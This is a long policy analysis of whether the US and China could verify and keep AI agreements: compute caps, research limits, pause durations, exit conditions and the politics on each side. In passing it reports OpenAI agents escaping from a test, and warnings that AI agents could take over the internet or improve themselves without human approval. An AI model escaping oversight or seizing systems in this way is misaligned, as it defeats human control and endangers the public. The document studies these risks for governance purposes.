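A cheater can also use fewer chips and wait longer. A site with 7,000 chips would draw 9.8 MW, just under the 10 MW needed for it to be recognisable in the satellite analysis, and would take 413 days to perform 10^26 FLOP. That would give informants and intelligence agencies more time to discover it. After a tenfold improvement in algorithms, the same site would need only 41 days for an equivalent run. Developers may also learn to spread one training run over many sites, each too small to attract attention. The 10 MW limit is uncertain because it rests on a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to recognise smaller sites.

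Barnett cites estimates that improvements in algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of three to 60 each year. At those rates, a tenfold cut would take seven months to two years. A ceiling on computing that inspectors could enforce when the presidents signed it might become unenforceable before the next American election, unless the governments lowered it and searched for smaller sites.

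Inspectors also have to find the site before the training ends. Barnett explains that a model trained on tens of thousands of chips can run on a few, and that a government could never prove it had deleted every copy. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds that the longer a pause in AI development lasts, the less time a country would have to respond if its rival secretly broke it. An inspection system that takes six months to confirm a suspicion might therefore be fast enough in the first year of a pause but too slow by the fifth.

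### Research leaves fewer traces

The governments could also restrict research to try to stop algorithms from improving. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how anyone could check such restrictions. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, but he does not claim that checking would be easy.

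Research on new ideas is hard to detect because it often needs few chips. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that developers had produced about half of the innovations with fewer than eight H100s, or around 10^21 FLOP. At the rate assumed above, eight chips would do that much computing in less than four days. They would draw 11 kilowatts, about as much as a home charger for an electric car. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

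Banned frontier AI research would be hard to detect, but two things would help inspectors. Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large model, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. Also, perhaps only tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, so inspectors would know whom to interview. Scher guesses that making such research a crime would cut it to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but he calls the figure speculative.

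He lists 28 possible measures. For detecting secret projects, he rates whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work most highly. Governments could offer informants money and asylum for their families. An American programme for reporting financial crime, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties collected, has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests surprise searches that the other side can't refuse, like those the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. No country has ever demanded a search under that convention, which suggests that governments hesitate to do so even when they have the right.

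For known companies, Scher prefers automatic checks. An AI system could read a company's code and alert inspectors only when it found forbidden research, so no foreigner would need to see the rest. Inspectors could also examine the code for every large training run on monitored chips. A secret team might invent a better method on eight chips, but using it on a large monitored cluster would reveal it to inspectors. This second check seems the most useful of his ideas, because it happens when the research again needs a lot of computing.

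It would not help against a hidden data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem. The danger will grow if AI systems can do the research themselves, since a secret project would then need chips but hardly any scientists who might expose it. He is unsure how well countries could verify a restriction on research. Some of the measures, such as software that monitors everything researchers do on their work computers, would also give any government a powerful tool for suppressing dissent.

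### Showing restraint without an agreement

A government can also try to reassure its rival unilaterally. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider a scenario in which the United States is close to building AI far stronger than anyone else's. Other governments might fear that the United States would use this AI to destroy them, and might attack before it could. Patell and Guest define restraint as a decision not to threaten the survival of other countries even if AI made doing so easy. This is a promise about how the United States would use its power, so it could still gain more by continuing to develop AI.

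Making the promise credible is the hard part. An American president could publicly declare that the United States would never use AI against another country's sovereignty, so that breaking the promise would damage the country's reputation. But a president who secretly planned an attack could make the same declaration and wait. Beijing could take the declaration as evidence of sincerity only if the harm from breaking it would outweigh anything an aggressive president could gain, and the gain from overwhelming power might be enormous. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving a rival. Beijing would also have to consider what the next president might want, and whether power might change what the present one wants.

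Patell and Guest discuss stronger steps that would make such an attack difficult or impossible, but the most effective ones depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. They conclude that it would be difficult for the United States to make its restraint credible if it were certain to have overwhelming AI soon. This becomes more feasible if China is unsure whether AI can give anyone that much power, whether the United States will get there, and whether it would want to attack. In that case, the United States only needs to reduce China's fear enough that war looks like the worse risk, and only until the balance changes.

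Those conditions resemble today's, so modest steps might help, and the two governments would not have to negotiate them or admit inspectors. However, Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated Google DeepMind's achievements as an extension of American state power, so a promise from the White House may not reassure Beijing unless it also covers what the companies build. Restraint also would not address loss of control, because a well-meaning government can still have an accident.

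### How much checking each agreement needs

Most forms of cooperation need far less than the full set of inspections.

| Agreement | Least verification it needs | Can each side do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Almost none: regular test messages, and the victim's own records of an attack | Yes, apart from answering the tests |
| Information exchange | None for public documents; engineers can try out a shared safeguard | Yes |
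| Joint testing of open-weight models | Each side reruns the other's public tests on a downloaded copy | Yes |
| Joint testing of closed models | A neutral institute or trusted cluster that releases only the scores | No |
| Red line on nuclear launch | No acceptable method exists, so it rests on each side's own interest in keeping it | No |
| Red line on agents that attack foreign computers | The victim's records, plus records that let a developer trace its agents | Partly |
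| Red line on dangerous abilities | Tests of every large declared model, and a search for undeclared ones | No |
| Ceiling on training compute | Chip counts, satellites and intelligence to find sites, then sensors and re-running to check them | Only the search for large sites |
| Restriction on research | Whistleblowers, interviews, code review and a watch on almost every AI chip | No |

Exceeding an agreed limit on compute would do far more harm than breaking an agreement to maintain a communication channel, so the compute limit needs much closer checking. The governments could make this easier by voluntarily sharing the locations of their largest data centres beforehand, leaving fewer sites to investigate later.

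With today's methods, a limit near 10^26 FLOP would have medium verifiability. Each country would probably notice a large, unconcealed new site, but it would need the other's help to learn what the chips inside were doing. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would have low verifiability, because 300 chips fit in an ordinary building. A restriction on research would also have low verifiability, at least until someone finds a way to locate small groups of chips.

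## Could they agree to limit or slow frontier AI development?

Trump says he and Xi both favour some limits on AI, but they have not defined any. Company leaders, researchers and think tanks have been more specific, and they want very different things.

### Four proposals

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). That report, by the Center for American Progress, a think tank, also calls for talks on pacing. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among developers, and international cooperation. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic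 CEO's AI Slowdown Call* reported that he wants AI to advance at a pace people can manage safely rather than stop.

Other proposals are stricter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. The AI Futures Project, a group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the most detailed timetable, Plan A, in *AI 2040* in July 2026. In this scenario the two governments agree in 2029 not to race, pause AI development in 2035 when AI systems match the top human experts, and resume it in 2040. The group calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction.

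| Proposal | Main advocates | What it would forbid | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pacing | Amodei, the employees, the Center for American Progress | Advancing faster than safety work can follow, though nobody has defined that speed | No end date |
| Cap on training compute | Scher and colleagues | Training any model with more than an agreed amount of compute | When experts agree that safety methods work and controls on misuse are strong |
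| Limits on AI systems that do AI research | The employees, Barnett | Letting models speed up the development of their successors beyond human control | Not stated |
| Full pause | AI Futures Project | Building anything more capable than the top human experts | Around 2040, if researchers can by then make AI systems reliably do what people intend |

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, because developers could otherwise use better algorithms to make up for a cap on compute. Limits on automated research are meant to prevent a feedback loop in which each model helps build a better one until people can no longer follow what is happening. Barnett would restrain models that can help in this way even if they were harmless themselves, because their successors might not be.

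Plan A combines several of these ideas. Before the pause, companies would train models only in data centres that both countries monitor. The models' capabilities would have to stay under a ceiling that the two governments raise together.

### Why each side would be tempted to cheat

Two governments that both want a limit may still fail to keep one. The table gives invented payoffs for one period, with the American payoff first.

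| | China holds back | China advances |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| US advances | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both governments prefer joint restraint to a race, but each gains by advancing, whatever the other does. Its payoff is 5 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other advances. If they choose only once, both will race, and each will get 1.

A long relationship can change this, because a government that cheats now loses the benefits of restraint later. Suppose that each side holds back until it catches the other advancing, and then races for good. Let w be the weight a government gives to the next period, so that with a weight of 0.5, a benefit next year counts half as much as the same benefit now. If cheating comes to light after one period:

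- keeping the agreement is worth 3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3 / (1 − w);
- cheating is worth 5 + w + w² + … = 5 + w / (1 − w);
- keeping it is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − w) + w = 5 − 4w, so w must be at least 0.5.

If the cheating stays hidden for three periods, the cheater collects 5 three times before the race begins:

- cheating is worth 5 + 5w + 5w² + w³ / (1 − w);
- keeping the agreement is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − w³) + w³ = 5 − 4w³;
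- w³ must be at least 0.5, so w must be at least about 0.79.

Faster detection makes an agreement possible between less patient governments. If cheating could stay hidden for 12 periods, each government would have to give future payoffs a weight of at least 0.94.

This reasoning assumes that the victim can still punish the cheater by restarting the race. If one undetected advance gave the cheater lasting superiority, it would collect 5 in every period. Cheating would then be worth 5 / (1 − w), which is more than the 3 / (1 − w) from keeping the agreement, whatever the value of w. The more weight a country put on future payoffs, the more it would gain by cheating.

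In an intermediate case, a secret advance has a chance p of being decisive and otherwise comes to light after one period. Restraint then holds only if w(1 − p) is at least 0.5. A government with w = 0.9 would keep the agreement as long as its chance of a decisive advance was below about 44%. Above 50%, even a perfectly patient government would cheat.

The payoff of 5 for cheating also assumes that the cheater can control what it builds. A government that expected its secret model to escape might value cheating at less than 3, the payoff for mutual restraint. It would then hold back even without inspections, as long as it believed the other side was holding back too. Officials' beliefs about loss of control in both countries may therefore matter as much as inspections.

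### How long a pause could last

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, adds time to this kind of game in *Agreements Have a Clock*, published in November 2026. In his main example, one country is six months behind the other. The country that is behind gets 81% of its initial progress by copying the leader and the rest from its own research.

If the leader stops with a six-month lead, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less left to copy as the gap narrows. When the follower's own research runs at a constant speed and copying contributes u times as much as that research, catching up takes (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u times the length of the original lead. With u at about 3.9, that is twice the lead.

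If both countries pause but one secretly continues, the other must discover this and respond before the cheater catches up. The time available to do so shrinks as the pause goes on, because both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later has more chips and closes the same gap faster.

| Months into the pause | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Slowest average time to detection that still deters cheating | Would both countries still pay for the monitoring? |
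|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 months | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 months | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 months | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 months | No |

Monitoring can deter cheating even if it takes 31 months on average to detect a programme that needs 12 months to succeed. Detection could come at any time, so the cheater has a 32% chance of being caught before it succeeds. That chance is enough to deter cheating in Gan's example, where a government's payoff is 3.2 for an unanswered advance, 2.5 for joint restraint and 1 for a race. However, a government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. With the payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 used earlier, the chance of being caught would have to be 50% to deter cheating.

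Faster detection costs more, and neither country will pay more than it gains from cooperating. In the example of a three-year pause, the agreement would therefore last 18.9 months. If a country needed two months to restart its own programme after discovering a breach, that would fall to 10.9 months. If both countries also had to do the same amount of safety research, cooperation would become more valuable and the agreement would last 25.5 months. Halving the monitoring cost would extend it to 31.8 months, close to the full three years, while doubling the cost would prevent it from starting.

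Plan A's pause would last 60 months. If it began in January 2035, it would break down in the summer of 2036 in Gan's main example. Gan concludes that Plan A's terms would have to extend this time limit, for example through cheaper monitoring or a quicker response, not that the plan must fail. Halting chip production would remove the limit, but Plan A counts on abundant computing power to make both countries rich during the slowdown.

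The plan's supporters expect that cheating would take much longer to succeed. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the plan, reports an estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips and move them into jointly audited data centres. A secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In Gan's scenario, the cheating country secretly continues its ordinary national programme and only has to overtake a rival that has stopped.

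Which estimate is closer to the truth depends mainly on whether inspectors can tell what known data centres are doing, and reliable methods for that mostly don't exist yet. The 1.5% figure may also be optimistic, since Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of around a million untraceable chips would be about 5% of the world's frontier AI chips.

An agreement is harder to maintain between countries that are more alike. If the follower had as much compute as the leader and no longer relied on copying, it would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months. That is too fast for an agreement to start at Gan's main monitoring cost. Plan A would deliberately make the countries more alike. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that it would attract Beijing by giving China access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to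 refuse. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment.

Very high risk can also undermine an agreement. When Gan uses the catastrophe risks from his own simulations, a race that begins at the start of the pause ends in disaster 80% of the time. A leader who caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than join that race, so its threat to restart development would not be credible. The threat becomes credible only after six months of safety research, and the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

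Gan chose the payoffs and costs as illustrations, so none of these dates is a forecast. He also leaves out the risk that inspections could expose military secrets, which might make governments less willing to accept monitoring than his model suggests. The more robust result is that a pause needs better monitoring each year if chips keep accumulating.

### When a limit should end

Governments would also want to know how they could leave an agreement. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke examined this question, assuming a cap on training compute that the parties could raise in steps. He reviewed eight existing treaty regimes, including those on nuclear weapons, warships and the ozone layer. None specifies an achievement that would end it, but most include terms for a dissatisfied country to leave.

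The right exit condition depends on the agreement's aim, and governments may have several: to prevent AI systems from acting beyond human control, to stop terrorists from engineering a pandemic, to keep military AI from upsetting deterrence, or to limit unemployment. Finke rated seven approaches by four criteria. He would rank accuracy first, meaning that the limit would loosen only once the danger had actually fallen. National sovereignty would come second, followed by how easily everyone could tell that the condition had been met, and then precedent.

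| Approach to ending the limit | Accuracy | Easy to tell when met | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exit condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI incidents for some time | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
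| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Agree on the conditions later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Progress in preparedness is the most accurate criterion for loosening a limit, but someone still has to measure it. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful answers. Nobody succeeded on all ten test cases, but when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. Countries that accepted the first result as proof of safety under a treaty would have loosened the limit too soon.

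A fixed end date is simple, but companies could spend the last year preparing to speed up development as soon as the limit expires. It also gives both governments less reason to comply. Neither has anything to lose by cheating in the final period, so each expects the other to cheat then. That gives both less reason to hold back in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Real governments may not reason that far ahead, but it would be safer to end the limit when some condition is met, on a date nobody knows in advance.

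Finke recommends a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for loosening it. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. Leaving the conditions until later would spare negotiators the hardest question at the start, but a government that wanted to resume racing would only have to reject every proposal for five years and then refuse the extension. A country could also withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest-built frontier data centre took to construct.

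### Whether restraint gets harder with delay

Neither government has to impose a limit now to keep the possibility open. Barnett argues that they could lose this possibility without noticing, because chips are spreading, algorithms are improving, and companies may build a dangerous model before anyone tries to stop them. He sorts such developments by whether governments could undo them:

- Governments could reverse a refusal to admit inspectors, or the political influence of AI companies.
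- They would struggle to recover chips that had spread to many countries, or to wean a society off AI once it depended on it.
- They could almost never undo a better algorithm or the release of a dangerous model.

Nobody knows where the point of no return lies. Barnett therefore recommends immediate, inexpensive steps that would not slow AI development: tracking chips, steering small customers towards renting computing power instead of buying it, and developing devices that can distinguish training from ordinary use.

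His advice to keep chip production in few hands is harder to reconcile with an agreement. He supports export controls on chipmaking equipment because inspectors would have fewer factories to watch. But Beijing sees these controls as an attempt to hold China back, and it has a strong reason to build its own factories.

Delay also has some advantages. Verification technology should improve, and a serious accident could persuade governments that are unwilling to accept limits today. Limits imposed before the danger is clear might needlessly block medical or economic benefits. These are good reasons to delay a cap, but not to delay counting chips, because a government would lose little if it never needed the count.

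### The pacing debate of 2026

Treasury Secretary Bessent rejected a pause on 8 September, shortly before he led the AI talks with China. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to the Center for American Progress. Five days later, after Amodei's essay appeared, Trump played down calls to slow AI development and said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026).

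Relying on an American lead has some merit, because a country that is ahead can slow down for safety without becoming vulnerable to its rival, which a country level with its rival cannot do. It also doesn't have to trust inspections that may not work. Gan's simulations partly support this. Catastrophe follows in 80% of cases if both countries race, but in 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months to do safety research. A joint pause of the same length lowers this only slightly further, to 27%. In these simulations, the United States could therefore pause for a while if it led, even if China didn't pause.

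But the lead would be gone by the end of those 12 months. The 29% figure also depends on the assumption that the first country to finish developing top-level AI can protect everyone from the other's accidents. If it can't, catastrophe follows a one-sided pause in 94% of cases. And a lead doesn't protect against an accident in the leading country, where OpenAI's agents escaped from their test in July.

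Amodei wants both a US lead over China and a slowdown in AI development. He warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, and also that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months unless researchers agreed to slow down. He asked Washington to withhold advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). In Gan's model, the two goals are compatible because slowing the follower's research or its copying would give the leader more time to pause or to respond to a breach. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, and halving the rate at which it copies the leader lengthens it to 14.9.

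Beijing objected to the combination. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance. The state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China. These statements reject Amodei's plan but leave open whether China would accept a slowdown that bound both countries equally, without new chip controls. Bessent's claim that China won't pause is therefore plausible but untested, at least in public.

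The Center for American Progress wanted American officials to test China's willingness to agree to limits by asking. It cites a post by China's state broadcaster before the September talks, which called for separating "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition" and mentioned joint testing and possible regulation of seriously harmful capabilities. The broadcaster also insisted that any rules bind American companies first. The think tank cautions against reading too much into one post, but argues that the Communist Party has a selfish reason to listen, because a runaway American model could cause chaos in China and threaten the party's rule.

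It proposed that American officials brief the Chinese on the Hugging Face attack, ask whether China was open to pacing, and then work towards five results:

- an emergency line for AI safety;
- a shared definition of a genuine security threat that would justify slowing down;
- a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting;
- a declaration that both countries will publish research on how to control AI;
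- a statement by the two presidents on loss of control and pacing.

At the September summit, the two countries agreed on paper to the emergency line, but the published texts mention neither pacing nor a threat that would trigger it. Defining such a threat would probably be the most useful next step, because it would not yet commit either country to slow down and would show whether they fear the same thing. If they agreed, for instance, that a model able to improve itself without human approval was such a threat, they would at least know which development should prompt them to resume talks.

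### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe an alternative that needs no treaty. They expect that if one state came close to building AI strong enough to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyber attacks on the training and in the extreme by bombing the data centre. They expect this threat to deter states from trying. They call the arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In the game above, sabotage would reduce the payoff of a secret advance, so it could work even where the threat to resume a race would come too late. But the rival must still find the project in time, which is as hard as catching a cheater under a treaty. It must also judge which projects are dangerous enough to attack, and a mistake could start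 a war between nuclear powers. An agreed limit would make that judgement easier, and Barnett thinks a limit would need some credible threat behind it, so the two approaches may work better together.

### How the four proposals compare

Tractability is medium for talks on pacing, since neither government has ruled them out. It is low for a cap strict enough to slow American companies, for binding limits on automated research and for a full pause, because Washington would have to give up its declared aim of winning the AI race. Verifiability is medium for a cap near 10^26 FLOP, low for limits on automated research, and low for pacing until somebody defines the permitted speed. For a pause, it would start at medium and fall as chips accumulated. Impact could be high for a pause or for limits on automated research, if developers used the time to learn how to control their systems. A cap alone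 would have medium impact, since better algorithms would make it less effective.

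## How much do politics in both capitals allow, and can small steps widen the room?

Even if both presidents favor a measure, officials must work out its details and companies must follow it. In both countries, the people who know most about AI models have little authority, and the officials who do have it are caught up in a dispute over chips.

### Washington

Trump's stated views leave room for an incident channel or an exchange of testing methods, but not for a treaty with international inspectors. After Shenzhen he told Fox News that he was open to reasonable rules but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", Frudd reports. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him freer to approve talks, according to The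 Straits Times. If so, he could become less willing if a Chinese model caught up.

Treasury Secretary Bessent leads on AI because the talks grew out of the trade negotiations he runs. His department also prepared Trump's May visit to Beijing, and Hass and Chan note in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI* that it wanted the presidents to discuss threats from non-state actors. But Treasury and the National Security Council also directed the chip controls of 16 November, so the main American advocate of dialogue helped produce the measure that most angered Beijing before the Shenzhen summit. This may protect the talks in Washington, where it is hard to call Bessent soft on China. It also gives Chinese negotiators reason to wonder whether he is preparing more restrictions.

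The Commerce Department houses the testing centre CAISI, now called CAISSI, and the office that controls chip exports. Both have had a difficult year. In April the White House pushed out the testing centre's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing evaluations while the government implemented a new executive order. The centre still published results on two Chinese models in July, so the pause either was short or had exceptions.

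UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, has demanded to know why the department did not act on a classified warning in May about Megaspeed. Several American agencies suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of smuggling Nvidia chips to China. A department facing that criticism probably won't volunteer to send its testers to a Chinese laboratory.

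Democrats won the midterm elections in November, and the new Congress takes office in January 2027. The Carnegie Endowment writes that Democrats have "the gavel and the purse" but that the executive branch still controls most of foreign policy. Congress can't negotiate with Beijing, but it could pass a law requiring companies to report incidents, which would give American negotiators something to offer if Trump signed it. Some Democrats want far more. Representative Yassamin Ansari called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, VOA reports. Democrats are also signalling that they will push for stricter chip controls, according to an analyst quoted by The Straits Times. The new Congress could therefore make American promises more credible but also make Beijing less inclined to accept them.

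Companies are divided too. OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed pacing the frontier, though Anthropic's chief executive also wants tighter chip controls. The industry's most prominent opponent of those controls was Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who resigned in November, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Singer wants developers to advise the government during any talks because they know best which details would give away secrets. But he warns that the companies have their own interests.

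### Beijing

China's public statements vary less. Xi repeats that AI must stay under human control. In May his Foreign Ministry said the two leading AI powers needed to work together to promote the technology's development, according to *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) in the state newspaper China Daily. Beijing also wants to steer AI governance towards the United Nations and a World AI Cooperation Organization it has proposed for Shanghai. Trump might refuse to sign a text if he expected Beijing to present it as a step towards global regulation.

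According to Asia Society, Xi has divided responsibility for AI among several senior leaders. Vice Premier He Lifeng conducts the trade talks, but another vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, oversees science and technology. Cai Qi, in effect Xi's chief of staff, sits on the party commission above the Cyberspace Administration. A warning from that regulator could reach Xi quickly through Cai, without passing through the officials who meet the Americans. The science ministry funds research and sometimes sends a vice minister to international safety meetings. The state planning agency has gained influence over AI but concentrates on data centres and industry.

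Chinese laboratories mainly want more computing power. Daniel Remler, the former State Department official, told the Los Angeles Times that the laboratories' leaders have complained openly about the shortage and that some doubt they will ever catch up. Chinese researchers also argue that they can't properly assess a model's safety without access to it. They are right, as the difficulty of testing closed American models shows, but officials in Washington easily take this argument as a request for American technology.

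Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies says that the Chinese see several AI races and care more about putting AI to work in factories and robots than about reaching AGI first. If he is right, China would give up less than the United States by accepting a limit on the largest models. Many Americans in the field can't believe that these are China's priorities, and Matt Sheehan of Carnegie says they suspect China has an AGI programme "hidden in the mountains somewhere".

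### Offices that do not match

Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, where the people who can test a frontier model are not the people who can give orders.

| Task | United States | China | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead the talks | Treasury | Vice Premier He Lifeng and the Commerce Ministry | Little, but neither side's negotiators supervise AI companies |
| Test models | The Commerce Department's testing centre, and the Energy Department's laboratories for nuclear risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutes | American testers work for the government, while the Chinese institutes belong to a loose network |
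| Give orders to developers | No agency has general authority over frontier models | The Cyberspace Administration, which clears AI services for public use | Beijing can promise things that Washington can't |
| Trace an intrusion | The cybersecurity agency CISA and the NSA | The national computer emergency team CNCERT/CC and the security ministries | Some of these agencies also spy on the other country |
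| Keep people in charge of military AI | The Pentagon | The armed forces, through the Central Military Commission | Trade negotiators on both sides have no authority over soldiers |

No single pair of offices could carry out every kind of agreement. CISA and CNCERT/CC could sensibly handle incident notices, because both already deal with attacks on computer networks. They would still need someone senior to call, probably at Treasury and on the commission where Cai sits. The Commerce Department's testing centre could meet Shanghai AI Laboratory to compare tests if a Chinese regulator came too. Those talks would start almost from nothing. Asia Society finds that American officials, including the centre's, have not seriously engaged with China's AI safety specialists.

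Nuclear, chemical and biological misuse might be an easier subject than cyber attacks, because neither government wants more countries or groups to acquire those weapons, while both want to keep their own cyber weapons. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024, and China's official safety framework lists all three kinds of misuse. But the best American testers work with classified information, so they could probably discuss which risks to test for but not the questions they use.

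The Asia Society thinks the 2024 Geneva talks lapsed mainly because they were run by diplomats and White House staff, not by an institution with technical skill and power over AI models. Sullivan's simpler explanation is that the incoming Trump team was not interested. A permanent office could not have changed the new president's mind, but it might have saved officials from starting over in 2026.

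### What the opponents of engagement say

Sullivan has observed that Beijing sees American limits as a trap, and the suspicion is reasonable. Amodei's plan for slowing AI came with a demand for tighter chip controls, and Washington issued new controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. American negotiators could respond by proposing measures that bind the leading country first. A ceiling just above the largest training run so far would stop American companies well before it stopped Chinese ones. A ban on open-weight models would not ease the suspicion, because it would fall mostly on Chinese companies.

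Some Americans see a trap as well. The Los Angeles Times describes a familiar pattern in which Beijing argues that it is behind and gets easier terms. Officials in Washington now believe that China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the cyber talks under President Obama both ended in agreements that hurt American companies. Identical duties, such as requiring each side to send the same notice within the same number of hours, would leave Beijing less room to seek easier terms.

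Whether China could use talks to gain time, as some fear, depends on what the United States gives up during them. So far the United States has given up nothing. American companies have kept releasing models, and the government has tightened its chip controls. The danger would be real if Washington held its companies back in the hope of a later treaty, because the American lead is only about four to nine months and Asia Society expects even a modest set of arrangements to take one or two years to build.

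Opponents have a stronger case when they warn about intelligence gathering. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND, points out that a developer could use a test of hacking skill to train a model to hack. Research into how models work internally, which is meant to make them safer, has in a few cases also inspired more efficient designs, which are especially useful to developers who are short of chips, as Chinese developers are. But these are reasons to choose topics carefully, since Bucknall and colleagues found that the risk varies a great deal between areas of research. An incident notice, for example, reveals little about how to build a model.

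Neither government trusts the other to control its laboratories. American officials know that Beijing can give its companies orders, but doubt that it would report what it found. Beijing sees American laboratories working closely with security agencies and concludes that the companies serve the state, so it may not believe Washington's claim that it can't compel them. A promise would be more credible if it concerned something the other side could observe, such as whether an intrusion stops after a complaint. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic start is for each side to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about them in its own system. Those explanations would at least show each government the limits of the other's legal powers.

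### Chips

Critics in Washington also expect Beijing to use safety talks to loosen export controls, as the Chinese delegates tried to do in Geneva. The controls of 16 November, which aim to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips they are barred from buying, have made that more likely. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that will give a Chinese company access to more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100s provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the rate assumed earlier for the H100, 750 chips would take more than ten years to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run, so the rule leaves Chinese companies enough rented computing power for small projects but not for a frontier model.

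China could lose a large share of its advanced computing power, depending on how strictly Washington enforces the rule. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) reports that before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected China to get nearly a third of that power from rented foreign data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips.

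A rule now requires suppliers to keep records of who uses the data centres they supply. Inspectors could use the same kind of records to check a limit on training, but for now only the United States benefits from them. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also dropped the Biden administration's licence requirement for exporting the parameters of closed models, which the Trump administration had said it would not enforce. This removes one legal obstacle to testing an American model at a neutral institute abroad, though the companies would still have to agree.

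Beijing evidently does not always make safety talks depend on chips. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the new US chip controls "economic coercion" and said they broke the understanding between the two sides, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. The Business Times describes a tacit understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions and China would keep exporting critical minerals. But Xi greeted Trump at the airport two days after the rule appeared, and the Chinese summary of their meeting promised more cooperation on AI.

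That may be harder to sustain in early 2027. In the National Committee on American Foreign Policy's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026), Amanda Hsiao of the consultancy Eurasia Group called the trade truce "tactical" and expected it to bring relative stability for the rest of 2026. The truce expires on 10 January, soon after the new Congress convenes. Foreign data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February to obtain licences. The incident channel might carry its first messages around then.

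American officials justify the controls partly by accusing Chinese developers of copying. In April 2026 the White House science office wrote of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, the Los Angeles Times reports. The office did not accuse the Chinese government of approving the campaigns, but it said that copying strips out a model's safeguards, which would make distillation a safety problem as well as a commercial one. Refusing to hold safety talks would not prevent distillation, because developers get the outputs they need by using the model.

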